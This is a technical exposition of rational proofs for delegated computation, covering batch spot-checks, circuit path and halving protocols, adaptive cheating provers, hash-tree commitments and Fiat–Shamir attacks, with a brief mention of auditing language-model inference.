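Belenkiy and colleagues let the boss recheck only a random part of the answers. In the version that Campanelli and Gennaro's 2015 paper analyzes, the prover sends answers to m tasks, and the verifier picks one at random and recomputes it. If the answer matches, the verifier pays R for the whole batch, and otherwise it pays nothing. If the prover has effort share gᵢ on task i, and g is the average over the batch, the chance of payment is at most

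(1/m) · [(g₁ + (1 − g₁)ε) + … + (gₘ + (1 − gₘ)ε)] = g + (1 − g)ε ≤ g + ε.

The condition therefore holds, with the batch in the role of a single task and mC as its honest cost.

A single mismatch must cost the prover the payment for the whole batch. If the verifier recomputed one answer in a hundred and withheld payment only for that answer when it was wrong, a prover that got everything wrong would still collect 99 percent of the money.

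The rule also keeps payments low. When ε is negligible, a prover with effort share g on a batch expects a profit of at most g(R − mC), which is highest at g = 1 as long as R exceeds the honest cost mC. A batch of 100 counts costs 10,000 units to compute, so a payment of 11,000 would be enough. Under Brier's rule, a single count that cost 100 units required a maximum payment of a million. An honest prover also knows exactly what it will receive, because the result of the check no longer depends on which bit the verifier reads.

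The verifier, however, saves work only on average. It has to repeat one full computation per batch of m tasks, so it does 1/m of the prover's work. To do only 1 percent, it needs batches of at least 100 tasks, and with a single task it saves nothing. It also has to be capable of the computation, so the method doesn't work for a phone that delegates a task too big for it to run. These limits don't apply to tasks whose answers are easy to check. For example, if the prover returns the prime factors of a number, the verifier can check them by multiplying them together.

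Checking batches by sampling is older than rational proofs. In *Uncheatable grid computing* (2004), Du, Jia and colleagues asked how a supervisor can make sure that a participant has computed f for every input on a list. Murugesan, a co-author, gives figures for molecular docking, which predicts how two molecules fit together. A docking job involves about 100 million energy calculations, and the supervisor repeats a sample of 1,000, or one in 100,000. Sending all the results would take 4.8 gigabytes. Instead, the participant first sends a short fingerprint that commits it to all of them and later reveals only the sampled ones, which reduces the traffic to 4 megabytes.

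### One check is often too few

Counting shows how much the size of ε matters. Suppose a prover answers 50 to all 100 tasks in a batch, which takes 100 units. With fair coin flips, it passes the one check 8 percent of the time. The prover can submit a hundred such batches with the 10,000 units that one honest batch takes, and earn about 8R. This is within the bound R + kRε, which allows up to 9R, but it is still far more than the R that the honest batch would earn.

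If the verifier instead recomputes two tasks and pays only if both answers match, a guessed batch passes 0.6 percent of the time. A hundred guessed batches then earn about 0.63R, less than one honest batch.

More checks also remove a tie that the definition permits, in which haste earns as much as care. Suppose guesses are almost never right and the verifier makes one check. A prover that computes half of each of two batches has an even chance of payment on each, so it earns R on average, the same as if it had finished one batch. The verifier may therefore end up with two half-finished batches. With two checks, each half-finished batch is paid for about a quarter of the time, so the prover earns about R/2 on average and does better to finish one. TIG Foundation's *Probabilistic Verification*, the documentation of a project in which participants submit batches of computed solutions, gives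 the same calculation for three checks. If half the solutions are fake, the chance of detection is 87.5 percent, and a participant who is caught has wasted the work spent on the real ones.

The same method works for yes/no tasks, even though a single answer reveals so little. Assume that both answers are equally likely and that a prover can do no better on a task than compute it or flip a coin. With effort share g, its answer is then right with probability g + (1 − g)/2 = (1 + g)/2. The verifier recomputes s different tasks from the batch and pays only if all s answers match. If the prover spreads its effort evenly, the chance of payment is

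((1 + g)/2)ˢ,

and an uneven spread with the same average can't improve on this. At g = 0 the formula gives 2⁻ˢ, and at g = 1 it gives 1. In between, its graph curves upward (it is convex), so it lies on or below the straight line that joins the two ends:

((1 + g)/2)ˢ ≤ g + (1 − g) · 2⁻ˢ ≤ g + 2⁻ˢ.

The condition therefore holds with ε = 2⁻ˢ. The straight line corresponds to a prover that computes the whole batch with probability g and otherwise guesses every answer, so the bound also covers provers that choose their effort separately for each batch.

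| Effort share | Chance of payment with 1 check | With 10 checks | With 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 20 checks, a prover that skips 1 percent of the work loses almost 10 percent of its expected reward. A prover that only guesses would need about a million batches to earn what an honest prover earns from one, or about a billion with 30 checks.

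This certainty requires larger batches. If the verifier wants to repeat only 1 percent of the work, 20 checks require a batch of 2,000 tasks, and the prover has to finish all of them before it receives anything. Batches must be even larger when one answer is much more common than the others. If 99 percent of the coins are valid, a prover that always answers "valid" passes s checks with probability 0.99ˢ. To get this below one in a million, the verifier has to make 1,375 checks, which at 1 percent of the work means a batch of 137,500 coins. The hash of the inner state is valuable here because, with it, two checks are enough to make guessing hopeless and half-finished batches unprofitable.

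Strict checking also punishes honest mistakes. If faulty hardware corrupts one answer in a thousand, an otherwise honest prover is paid 98 percent of the time with 20 checks, but only about a quarter of the time with 1,375. A verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would then need even more checks to catch provers who guess.

Checking answers by recomputing them is what requires large batches and a verifier that can do the work itself. *Fine-Grained Secure Computation*, by Campanelli and Gennaro, suggests paying only for answers that come with a valid proof of correctness, where forging a proof for a wrong answer takes more computation than finding the right answer and proving it. A prover in a hurry then gains nothing from a wrong answer. The construction guarantees this only for a limited class of functions, and it measures computation by the number of steps that must run one after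 another, whereas a compute budget limits the total number of steps. For each new function, the verifier must also do about as much preparatory work as computing the function once, though it can reuse that preparation for later inputs.

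## Can each answer be checked without redoing the computation?

A verifier that can do the computation itself can make careless answers unprofitable by recomputing one answer per batch. A weaker verifier can check part of the computation instead. Azar and Micali published a protocol for this in 2013, and Campanelli and Gennaro added two more in 2015 and 2017. In all three, the prover discloses some of the steps that led to its answer, and the verifier tests one randomly chosen step or chain of steps. The verifier pays a fixed sum R if the test passes and nothing otherwise. Careless answers are then unprofitable as long as a prover's chance of payment is never noticeably higher than the share of the full work it did.

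### One gate out of a million

The 2013 protocol treats the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two values into one, for example by AND, OR or addition. The protocol has three steps.

1. The prover evaluates the circuit and writes the value of every gate into trusted storage, which both parties can read and the prover can't change afterwards.
2. The verifier picks a gate at random, reads its value and its two inputs, and checks that they fit together. If the gate takes its inputs directly from x, the verifier also compares them with x.
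3. The verifier pays R if everything fits and nothing otherwise.

The verifier reads only a few values, however large the circuit is. In Azar's version, choosing the gate, finding its inputs and working out the payment takes time proportional to log n. In classical spot checks, the verifier also reads only a few positions, but it needs time at least proportional to the length of the input.

If a circuit has S gates and the prover's output is wrong, there is a first gate, working up from the input, whose value is wrong. Both inputs of that gate are right, so they don't fit its value, and the verifier will notice if it picks this gate. It picks this gate with probability 1/S, so the reward gap is R/S. For a circuit of a million gates, a prover with one bad gate loses only a millionth of R on average. The classical spot checks avoid this by encoding the values so that a single error shows up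 in many places.

A recent system for language models has the same weakness. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a run of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, into 163 parts. The prover first commits to the values at all the boundaries between parts. It then proves that five parts are correct: the first, the last, and three that the verifier draws at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 parts is false, the draw includes it with probability 3/161, or just under 2 percent. Catching the same error with 95 percent probability would take 160 independent audits.

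Lim and Yong also show why the prover must fix the values before the draw and have no influence over it. If the draw depends only on the prover's own commitments, a cheating prover can change a value, see which parts are drawn, and try again until the false part isn't drawn. With GPT-2, a much smaller model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

Whether reward follows effort depends on which steps count as effort. Suppose writing a gate's value into storage takes one unit of effort and computing it takes none. A prover that writes values for s of the S gates can pass only if the verifier picks one of those gates, so its chance of payment is at most s/S. This is also its share of the full effort, so the condition holds with ε = 0. The proof needs no assumption about how hard the values are to guess, because writing a guess takes as much effort as writing a computed value.

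Now suppose computing costs one unit per gate and writing is free, which is closer to most real computations. The chance of payment is still the fraction of gates that fit, but the prover can make gates fit without computing them. A guessed bit is right about half the time. Filling the storage with zeros can work better. In a circuit of AND and OR gates, two zeros always give a zero, so every gate fits except some of those that read x directly. If 1,000 of a million gates read x, a prover who writes only zeros earns at least 99.9 percent of R on average. The verifier would have to test about 4,600 gates, and pay only if all fit, to cut this prover's chance of payment to 1 percent.

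Azar extends the protocol to harder problems, where a careless prover can earn more even if writing an answer takes a lot of work. One is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses of a formula, where a clause is a condition such as "a or b or not c". The prover sends the assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, and the verifier picks a clause at random and pays $1,000 if the assignment satisfies it. (A further payment of at most $2, by Brier's rule, gets the prover to state how many clauses are satisfied.) Finding the best assignment may take exponential time. But an assignment chosen by coin flips satisfies seven out of eight three-variable clauses on average, so it earns about $875, and two such answers earn more than one perfect answer.

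### Following one path through a circuit

Campanelli and Gennaro's 2015 protocol does not require the storage. The prover reveals values only when the verifier asks for them, and the verifier follows a single path from the circuit's output to its input.

1. The prover evaluates the circuit and sends the output.
2. The prover sends the two values that went into the last gate. The verifier applies the gate to them and pays nothing if the result differs from the output.
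3. The verifier flips a coin to pick one of the two values. The prover now has to back up that value in the same way, with the two inputs of the gate that produced it.
4. At the bottom, where a gate takes its inputs from x, the verifier reads both of them in x. It pays R if they match what the prover sent.

For example, a circuit can add 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 in neighboring pairs. The first sums are 4, 5, 14 and 8, the next are 9 and 22, and the total is 31. An honest prover sends 31, then 9 and 22. If the coin selects 22, the prover sends 14 and 8. If the next coin selects 14, the prover sends 5 and 9, and the verifier checks these two numbers against the input. The verifier does three additions and reads two input numbers, while the full computation does seven additions and reads all eight. With 1,048,576 input numbers, the verifier would do 20 additions and still read only two of them.

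A prover that claims 32 must send two values that add up to 32, so at least one of them must be wrong. It does best to send one true value, say 9, and one false one, 23. If the coin selects 9, the prover can answer truthfully from then on and receives R. If it selects 23, the prover again sends one true value, 14, and one false one, 9, which should be 8. If the next coin selects this false 9, the prover can no longer hide the error, because the verifier reads 2 and 6 in the input.

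Let p(d) be the best possible chance of being paid for a wrong output when the circuit has d layers of gates, its depth. At least half the time, the coin selects a wrong value, and the prover then faces the same problem with one layer fewer. Even if it is safe the rest of the time,

p(d) ≤ ½ · p(d − 1) + ½.

From this the 2015 paper derives the bound 1 − 2^(−d), and it adds that some prover reaches this figure exactly. The base case shows that the bound is too generous. With a single gate, the verifier reads both inputs itself and catches every wrong output, so p(1) is 0, where the formula gives 1/2. Starting from 0, the recursion leads to

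p(d) = 1 − 2^(−(d − 1)).

The bound is therefore valid, but the verifier is twice as likely to catch a wrong answer as the paper states. For the eight numbers, the chance is 1/4 instead of 1/8.

The chance of catching a wrong answer halves with each additional layer, so the protocol suits only shallow circuits, whose depth grows no faster than log n. Adding a million numbers takes 20 layers, and the verifier then catches a wrong total only if its coin flips select one particular path out of 524,288. The verifier could make many passes and pay only if all of them succeed, but it would need about 2.4 million passes to catch a wrong total with 99 percent probability, which is far more work than adding the numbers.

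Campanelli and colleagues use the protocol to evaluate a polynomial at a point t. The verifier computes t, t², t⁴ and so on by repeated squaring, and the prover does the rest of the evaluation with a shallow circuit. The verifier looks up only a few of the polynomial's coefficients, in time proportional to the logarithm of its degree.

### What a half-finished circuit earns

The prover that almost always gets away with a false total has done nearly all the additions, because it needs the true values to send alongside the false ones. A prover that skips many of the additions knows far fewer true values, so a few passes might be enough to stop it. The 2015 paper proves a result of this kind for provers that do all their computing before the verifier's first question, and for what it calls regular circuits. In these circuits, the gates lie in layers, and each gate takes its two inputs from two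 different gates in the layer below. The tree of additions is an example.

According to the paper, if such a prover can compute only a limited number of gates, it should compute every gate up to a certain height h, counted in layers from the bottom, and nothing above. If some finished pieces of the circuit are taller than others, the prover can skip the top gate of a taller piece, which leaves two pieces that are one layer shorter. The saved step is enough to join two of the originally shorter pieces into one that is a layer taller. Each such exchange raises the chance of payment under the paper's formula, so the prover should continue until all the pieces have the same height. The circuit's regular layout ensures that the pieces always fit together.

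Suppose a prover computes everything up to height h and invents the values above it. Its true values are first used one layer higher, and from there it can hide the error from all but one path in 2ʰ, so its chance of payment is 1 − 2^(−h). In a tree of additions, half the gates are in the bottom layer, a quarter in the next and so on, so the gates up to height h make up the same fraction of the total, or very slightly more. After a single pass, the prover's expected reward is therefore almost proportional to the work it did.

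The same reasoning applies to the paper's main application, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used by many volunteer computing projects. The circuit that computes a single output value of the FFT has the same shape as the addition tree, but its gates do slightly more than add. The paper concludes that a constant number of passes is enough, however long the signal is.

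However, the argument has a gap, which the eight-number example shows. Suppose a prover computes only two of the seven additions, 3 + 1 = 4 and 5 + 9 = 14. It claims a total of 40 and splits it into 10 and 30. If the verifier asks about the 10, the prover sends 4 and 6; if about the 30, it sends 14 and 16. Two of the four possible paths end at a true sum, so the prover receives R half the time. According to the paper, a prover would need to compute the whole bottom layer, which is four additions, to have this chance. The paper assumes that a path that enters a finished piece can still expose the error there, but a prover that has computed only one of a gate's two inputs can send that value truthfully and put the whole error in the other.

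In a large tree, this prover earns half the reward for a quarter of the additions, plus a negligible number of subtractions to make its claims add up. With the work of one honest answer, it can do this on four tasks and earn 2R. The damage is limited, though, because a prover with false sums in the bottom layer can skip only those sums and the additions above them. The following figures for a large tree are based on the largest possible saving, assuming that the prover can't guess sums it hasn't computed.

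| Share of the additions computed | Best chance of payment with 1 pass | With 3 passes | With 11 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 75% | 42.2% | 4.2% |
| 69% | 87.5% | 67.0% | 23.0% |
| 81% | 93.8% | 82.4% | 49.2% |
| 89% | 96.9% | 90.9% | 70.5% |

With three passes, no such prover earns more than about 2 percent above the honest reward for the same amount of computation, whatever the size of the tree. The paper's conclusion about the FFT therefore still holds if the verifier accepts a small excess. Removing the excess completely takes more passes as the tree gets deeper. For a million numbers it takes 11 passes, in which the verifier does 220 additions and the prover does a little over a million.

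Other regular circuits are less favorable. If a task needs all the output values of an FFT, every layer has the same number of gates. A prover that finishes 19 of 20 layers has done 95 percent of the work but is caught on only one path in 524,288, so the verifier would need about 27,000 passes. For one such task, multiplying the coefficients of two polynomials pairwise and adding the products, the 2015 paper combines many passes with recomputing one answer per batch.

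### The same check on a neural network

Campanelli and Gennaro have since adapted the path check to AI models. In Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover runs a neural network and commits to every neuron's activation, which is the number the neuron passes on. The verifier picks a neuron in the output layer and recomputes its activation from all the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

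The researchers first considered testing one random neuron, much as the 2013 protocol tests one random gate. Their experiments showed that when a server runs a different model, the differences usually appear only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer tends to pass. A path includes a neuron from every layer, so it also tests the late ones. In experiments with image classifiers and the language model Llama-2-7B, the path check caught the server every time it substituted a model that behaved very differently. It also cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

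The guarantee differs in kind from the one for the addition tree. A neuron may have thousands of inputs, so in the worst case a prover's error could escape the check with probability far above one half. Anchuri and colleagues conjecture that it is hard to forge activations that are consistent along most paths, and the forging methods they tried failed. Their formal framework covers only a server that substitutes a model with substantially different behavior.

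### Halving a long computation

Many programs make poor circuits because each step depends on the one before. A program with a million such steps has a depth of about a million, and the path protocol would practically never catch a wrong answer. Campanelli and Gennaro's 2017 protocol handles such programs as long as they use little memory. It works with snapshots, complete records of the program's state at one moment, including everything in its memory. (The technical term is configuration.)

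1. The prover runs the program and sends the last snapshot, which contains the answer, and the number of steps, T. The verifier already knows the first snapshot.
2. The prover sends the snapshot from the middle of the run.
3. The verifier flips a coin to pick the first or the second half, and the two repeat step 2 with that half.
4. After about log₂ T rounds, only two neighboring snapshots are left. The verifier carries out one step of the program to see whether the first leads to the second, and pays R if it does and nothing otherwise.

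If the last snapshot is wrong, no correct run leads to it from the beginning. Whatever the prover sends as the middle, at least one half must then contain a mistake, and the coin selects a faulty half with probability at least 1/2. After log₂ T flips, the verifier has at least a 1/T chance of reaching a false step. For a million steps, that is at least one in a million, which is small but far larger than the chance the path protocol would give.

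The verifier has to read about log₂ T snapshots. If the program runs for 1,048,576 steps and needs a kilobyte of memory, the snapshots total 21 kilobytes. If it needs a gigabyte, they total 21 gigabytes.

To show that reward follows effort, Campanelli and Gennaro assume that nobody can produce correct transitions faster than by running the program. A transition is a pair of snapshots in which the first leads to the second in one step. They assume that, for random inputs, a machine that runs for t steps produces more than t correct transitions with probability at most ε. A prover that spends t steps before the verifier's first question and computes nothing later therefore has at most t correct transitions, except with probability at most ε. The verifier's final check lands on one of them with probability at most t/T, the prover's share of the full effort. The chance of payment is therefore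 at most t/T + ε, and one pass is enough.

This made the protocol the first sequentially composable rational proof for a well-defined complexity class, meaning a set of problems defined only by the resources needed to solve them. The 2015 result covers circuits of a suitable shape, so a user has to examine the circuit to know whether the result applies. The 2017 protocol covers every problem that a program can solve in polynomial time within a given amount of memory, provided the assumption holds for that program. If the memory grows no faster than a power of log n, the same is true of the verifier's work. Campanelli and Gennaro also extend the basic protocol to programs that make random choices. The verifier sends the prover a short random string, and a known generator stretches it into all the random bits the program needs.

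Counting the 1s in a string shows how strong the assumption about transitions is. The program reads the string bit by bit, and a snapshot is its position and the count so far. Take a string of 1,048,576 bits, 60 percent of them 1s. A prover that reads nothing can claim that every bit is a 1, so the count always equals the position. After 20 rounds, the verifier reads a single bit and finds a 1 in 60 percent of cases, so the careless prover earns 0.6R on average. Repetition works well here, because if the prover must pass the check 20 times to be paid, its chance of payment falls to about 4 in 100,000.

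Repetition does not always help. Suppose the program has a waiting state that it never leaves. Two copies of a snapshot of this state form a correct transition, so a prover could send this one snapshot for every moment between the beginning and the end. Only the transitions at the two ends would be false, and the prover would receive R in all but about two cases in a million after computing a single transition. The assumption, read literally, doesn't exclude this, because it concerns the number of transitions a machine produces, not the number of positions where it can use them. The proof needs the stronger claim that filling t positions correctly takes t steps. A designer can remove waiting states, but the trick also works with any state from which the prover can predict the program's course by a formula, as in the counting example.

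### Weak interactive proofs

A weak interactive proof, unlike an ordinary one, only requires the verifier to reject a false claim with probability at least 1/nᵏ, where n is the input length and k is a fixed number, so the verifier may accept false claims nearly all the time. If the verifier pays R when it accepts and nothing when it rejects, this gives a rational proof with a reward gap of at least R/nᵏ. All three protocols are of this kind, for circuits of polynomial size, circuits of logarithmic depth and programs that run in polynomial time.

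Repeating a weak interactive proof often enough turns it into an ordinary one, but the verifier then loses the main advantage of having little work to do. For a single task, the verifier can raise the payment instead. With a reward gap of only R/T, the multiplier formula requires R to be about T times the cost of the computation. If a program's million steps cost a dollar in total, R would be about a million dollars. If the chance of payment instead matches the share of the effort the prover makes, R only needs to exceed one dollar, as with recomputed batches. The required payment, like the guarantee for many tasks, therefore depends on the assumptions about effort.

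In 2017, every known sequentially composable rational proof was a weak interactive proof. Campanelli and Gennaro left open whether all such proofs must be. Scoring rules seem unsuited to sequential composition, but nobody had ruled out a scoring rule that pays very little for wrong answers. Weak interactive proofs also looked at least as powerful as scoring rules for single tasks, because every class of problems with a known scoring-rule protocol had a weak interactive proof of similar efficiency. Small-memory computations were the first class for which only a weak interactive proof was known.

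### Computations that remain uncovered

Neither the path protocol nor the halving protocol suits long computations that need a lot of memory. Training a neural network is an example, because each step starts from the result of the previous one and changes many parameters. For a run of a million steps with 100 gigabytes of memory, the prover would have to send about two terabytes of snapshots, and the verifier would have to run a training step itself. The storage protocol works for a circuit of any depth, but it needs trusted storage for every gate value, and it ties reward to effort only when most of the effort goes into writing to storage. In 2017 it was an open question, even for a single task, whether every polynomial-time computation has a rational proof whose verifier does less work than reading the input.

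Campanelli and Gennaro give a reason to doubt that every polynomial-time problem has a rational proof with a constant number of rounds, a very fast verifier and only c · log₂ n bits exchanged between prover and verifier. A conversation that short can take at most nᶜ different courses. A parallel computer could examine all of them at once, estimate the average reward for each and take the answer from the one that pays best, since the correct answer earns the most. If every polynomial-time problem had such a proof, parallel computers could solve all of these problems in very little time, which most researchers consider unlikely.

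A similar argument applies to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Campanelli and colleagues show that if these problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, a conversation of logarithmic length can't give them a noticeable reward gap, however many rounds it has.

The same paper gets around the limits for polynomial-time computations by assuming that the prover can't break certain cryptographic schemes. A proof that relies on such an assumption is called an argument. The paper's rational arguments work for every polynomial-time computation and run on ordinary hardware. The verifier's work grows only with the length of the answer and the logarithms of the input size and the computation size. But the guarantee covers only a single task, so it doesn't protect against a prover with many other tasks waiting.

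## What if the prover computes only what it is asked about?

The path protocol and the halving protocol remove the incentive to hurry only if the prover does all its computing before the verifier's first question. But nothing in the protocols stops the prover from waiting for each question and then computing only what the answer requires. A prover that does this is called adaptive. The 2015 paper assumed that provers are not adaptive and suggested that this assumption merely simplified the proof. Two years later, Campanelli and Gennaro described an adaptive strategy that earns almost the full reward in the halving protocol for very little work.

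Recomputing one answer per batch avoids this weakness because the prover sends all its answers before the verifier picks one to recompute. Azar and Micali's 2013 protocol also avoids it, because the prover first writes every gate value into trusted storage.

### Nine additions instead of a thousand

An adaptive prover can exploit the path protocol just as easily. A tree that adds 1,024 numbers in ten layers requires 1,023 additions.

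1. It claims any total it likes. At each of the first six gates, it sends any two numbers that add up to the value in question, for example 5,000 and 0 for 5,000.
2. After six coin flips, the verifier has reached a gate that stands for the sum of only 16 inputs. The prover now adds up eight of them, which takes seven additions, and sends this true sum along with a false number that makes the two fit.
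3. If the coin picks the true sum, the prover already has every value it needs to answer truthfully to the end, and it receives R. If the coin picks the false number, the prover does the same with the other eight inputs, using three additions, and if necessary with the last four, using one.

The prover fails only if the coin picks the false number three times in a row, so it receives R with probability 7/8. On average it does 7 + 3/2 + 1/4 = 8.75 additions, plus fewer than two subtractions to find the false numbers. With the computation needed to find one total honestly, it can do this on 97 tasks and earn about 85R.

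A prover that has to choose its additions in advance needs far more of them for the same chance:

| Chance of payment in one pass | Additions by an adaptive prover (average) | Additions chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 256 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 512 |
| 87.5% | 8.75 | 704 |
| 93.75% | 19.4 | 832 |

The amount of work an adaptive prover must do depends on the chance of passing it wants, not on the size of the tree, so its incentive to skip work is greatest on large tasks. For a million numbers, 11 passes were enough to stop a prover that computes in advance from gaining anything. But an adaptive prover that starts computing when 256 inputs remain survives each pass with probability 127/128, so it survives all 11 passes 92 percent of the time, with fewer than 1,900 of the million additions.

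The 2015 paper does give one condition that covers adaptive provers, which is that the verifier makes enough passes to catch a wrong answer almost every time, however much the prover has computed. For 1,024 numbers, this takes about 3,500 passes, in which the verifier does in total 35 times as many additions as the task requires.

In the halving protocol, Campanelli and Gennaro's adaptive prover invents snapshots until the end and then computes one genuine step of the program. They write that it fails only if the final check involves the program's first snapshot, which is very unlikely. This overstates the prover's chances, because one genuine step gives it only an even chance of passing. When two invented snapshots are two steps apart, the prover has to supply the one between them. It can run the program for one step from the earlier snapshot, but the result will almost certainly not lead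 to the later one.

The prover can do better by starting to compute sooner, when the two snapshots are 1,024 steps apart. It then fails only once in 1,024 attempts and runs about 683 steps on average. For a program with 1,048,576 steps, it can complete about 1,500 tasks with the computation of one honest run, and nearly all of them earn R. The protocol therefore fails against adaptive provers much as the paper says.

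### A deadline for every reply

One remedy that Campanelli and Gennaro discuss is to demand each reply immediately and pay nothing if it comes late. An honest prover then has no time to recompute anything either, so it must store every intermediate result. These results take up a few megabytes for the million-number tree. For a program with a million steps, they take up a gigabyte if each snapshot is a kilobyte, and a petabyte if each is a gigabyte.

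The main difficulty, as they point out, is that a message usually takes longer to cross the network than the cheat takes to compute. A processor that does a billion additions per second needs about ten nanoseconds for nine of them, while a reply from another city may take ten milliseconds, a million times as long.

Longer tasks don't help. Suppose a program runs for an hour at a billion steps per second, and the verifier allows 0.1 seconds of computing per reply. The prover invents snapshots until the two in question are 0.2 seconds apart. From then on, it can compute every midpoint within the limit. It fails about once in 200 million attempts and computes for an average of 0.13 seconds instead of an hour.

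A deadline could work if the smallest unit of the computation took much longer than a reply. The verifier could stop halving once the two snapshots are ten seconds apart and rerun those ten seconds itself. A prover that had invented both snapshots would need a machine about a hundred times faster than expected to connect them in time. But the verifier would need a machine that can run the program, and would have to do 1/360 of the work.

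An honest prover can also miss a deadline by accident. If one reply in a thousand is late this way, the prover loses its payment in about 2 percent of 20-round conversations. In 2017 Campanelli and Gennaro left open whether a looser timing rule would be enough, or whether some protocol could withstand adaptive provers with no timing rule at all.

### Fixing the values before the questions

The other remedy is to make the prover commit to all its intermediate values first. It can do this with a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree). The prover hashes every value, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it sends to the verifier. When the verifier later asks for one of a million values, the prover sends that value and 20 hashes from the tree, one per level. The verifier uses them to recompute the final hash and pays nothing if the result differs from the hash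 the prover first sent.

The prover then gains nothing by waiting for the questions, because it can no longer change its values to suit them. In the tree of 1,024 numbers, it again has to do 256 additions, instead of one, for an even chance of payment.

Without a deadline, the honest prover also needs less memory. It can keep only the hashes, which take about 67 megabytes for a million snapshots of any size, and rerun parts of the program when the verifier asks for a snapshot. Together, these reruns take at most as long as the original run. The verifier can also send all its coin flips in one message, because the prover's values no longer depend on when it learns the flips. This replaces 20 rounds of questions with one.

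Hashing two numbers takes much longer than adding them, so for a plain sum, the hashing for the commitment takes the honest prover many times longer than the task. The commitment is better suited to computations whose individual steps take a long time. If the snapshots are large, the prover also has to organize its memory as a hash tree so that it only rehashes the parts that change.

A commitment is binding only if the prover can't find two different values with the same hash. The guarantee therefore covers only provers with limited computing power, which turns the rational proof into a rational argument. The scheme also still depends on correct steps being hard to guess, because a prover can commit to values it predicted with a formula. Campanelli and Gennaro don't analyze either remedy in detail.

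### Letting a hash replace the verifier's coins

Even a single round of questions is inconvenient in some settings. Campanelli and Datta (2024) have in mind smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money. A smart contract would be a good verifier because it pays automatically, so the prover doesn't have to trust it, and because it benefits from having very little to read. But exchanging messages with it is slow, and the prover has to stay online throughout.

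The usual way to avoid back-and-forth between the verifier and the prover is the Fiat–Shamir transform. It replaces the verifier's coin flips with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, so the prover can work out the questions itself and submit all its answers in one message. But the prover can also change its message and hash again until it gets questions that suit it, as Lim and Yong showed for audits of language models.

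This freedom to retry does little harm to an ordinary interactive proof with a tiny error. If a false claim gets through once in 10³⁰ attempts, a prover with a billion attempts still has almost no chance. According to *How hard are verifiable delay functions?* (2022), the transformed proof is safe if the original error is negligible and the hash function behaves like a truly random one. But a rational proof may let false claims through almost every time, relying on a small average loss to deter the prover, and retrying lets the prover avoid that loss.

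Campanelli and colleagues left open how far the transform works for rational arguments. Campanelli and Datta later applied it to the counting and path protocols, and both protocols lost their guarantee.

In their simpler version, the hash covers the function, the claimed answer and the prover's messages, but not the input, because the verifier reads only a few bits of it. Suppose the verifier uses the path protocol to check whether 1,024 bits are all 1s. The attacker prepares an honest proof for a string of 1,024 1s. It knows from the hashes which two bits the verifier will read, so it changes one of the other 1,022 to a 0. The claim is now false, but the messages, the questions and the two bits are the same as before, so the verifier pays R.

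In a stronger version, the verifier also has a hash of the entire input, and the questions depend on it. Changing a bit now changes the questions, but the attacker can still retry. For the counting protocol, Campanelli and Datta's attack works like this with 100 bits:

1. The attacker fixes a string of 50 ones followed by 50 zeros. It looks for a threshold t above 50 at which it can get away with the false claim that the string has at least t ones.
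2. It starts with t = 51, announces a count of 51 and computes the hash, which determines the position that the verifier will read.
3. If the position is in the first half, the verifier will find a 1, and the attacker submits the claim. Otherwise it moves on to t = 52, which gives a new hash and a new position.

Each attempt succeeds half the time, and the chance that all 50 fail is less than one in 10¹⁵. An honest prover earns 1.50 on this string. A prover that falsely reports a count of 51 earns 1.52 when the verifier reads a 1, and one that reports a higher count earns even more.

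An attacker of the path protocol looks for a favorable first coin flip. Each time it replaces an AND gate whose inputs are both 0 with an OR gate, the circuit's output stays the same and the attacker gets a new flip.

In both attacks on the stronger version, the attacker chooses the function and the input, which the verifier normally does. For counting, the attacker doesn't need to choose either, because it can get a new hash by announcing a different count. Suppose the verifier sets the task and the string has 60 ones among 100 bits. A prover can compute the hash for an announced count of 100 and read the bit at the resulting position. If the bit is a 1, announcing 100 earns 2. If it is a 0, the prover tries 99, then 98 and so on until it finds a 1. On average it reads fewer than two bits and earns almost 2, while an honest prover reads all 100 and can expect 1.52.

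With the hash, a careless answer earns almost a third more than a correct one even on a single task, and a multiplier increases the difference.

Campanelli and Datta expect similar attacks to work on other rational proofs, but leave a general proof for future work. A smart contract could instead take its coin flips from a public random number that appears only after the prover commits to its values, though the prover would still need to send a second message.

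Later research has found problems with the transform in ordinary proofs too. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attack a widely used proof system based on the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. For any concrete hash function, they can construct a circuit and a false statement about it with a proof that the verifier accepts. They can also rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same function but admits a false proof of whatever output they want. A verifier that receives the circuit from someone else would therefore have to examine how it is written as well as what it computes.

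A commitment doesn't always solve the problem either. Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, discuss a classic design in which the prover commits to a long proof and a hash selects the positions to check. With certain commitment schemes, this design is insecure no matter which hash function it uses. They show how to make it secure with a special kind of commitment and a standard assumption that a mathematical problem is hard.

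### More passes or more work

Campanelli and colleagues' practical rational arguments of 2024 use the path protocol as a component, so a prover that always gives wrong answers may lose only about 1/T of its payment, where T is roughly the size of the computation. In an appendix, they suggest repeating the check. With r passes the loss is at least

1 − (1 − 1/T)ʳ

of the payment, so a loss of ε takes about εT passes when ε is small. A verifier that wants to make fewer passes than the input has bits can't ask for a fixed percentage on large tasks. They therefore let ε shrink slowly as T grows, for example as one over the cube root of T. This keeps the number of passes below the input length n as long as T grows more slowly than n to the power 1.5.

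For T = 2²⁰, the cube root is about 102, so the prover loses about 1 percent of its payment (the paper gives 5 percent), and the verifier makes about 10,300 passes. On a single task, this reduces the payment needed to deter wrong answers from about a million times the cost of the computation to about a hundred times.

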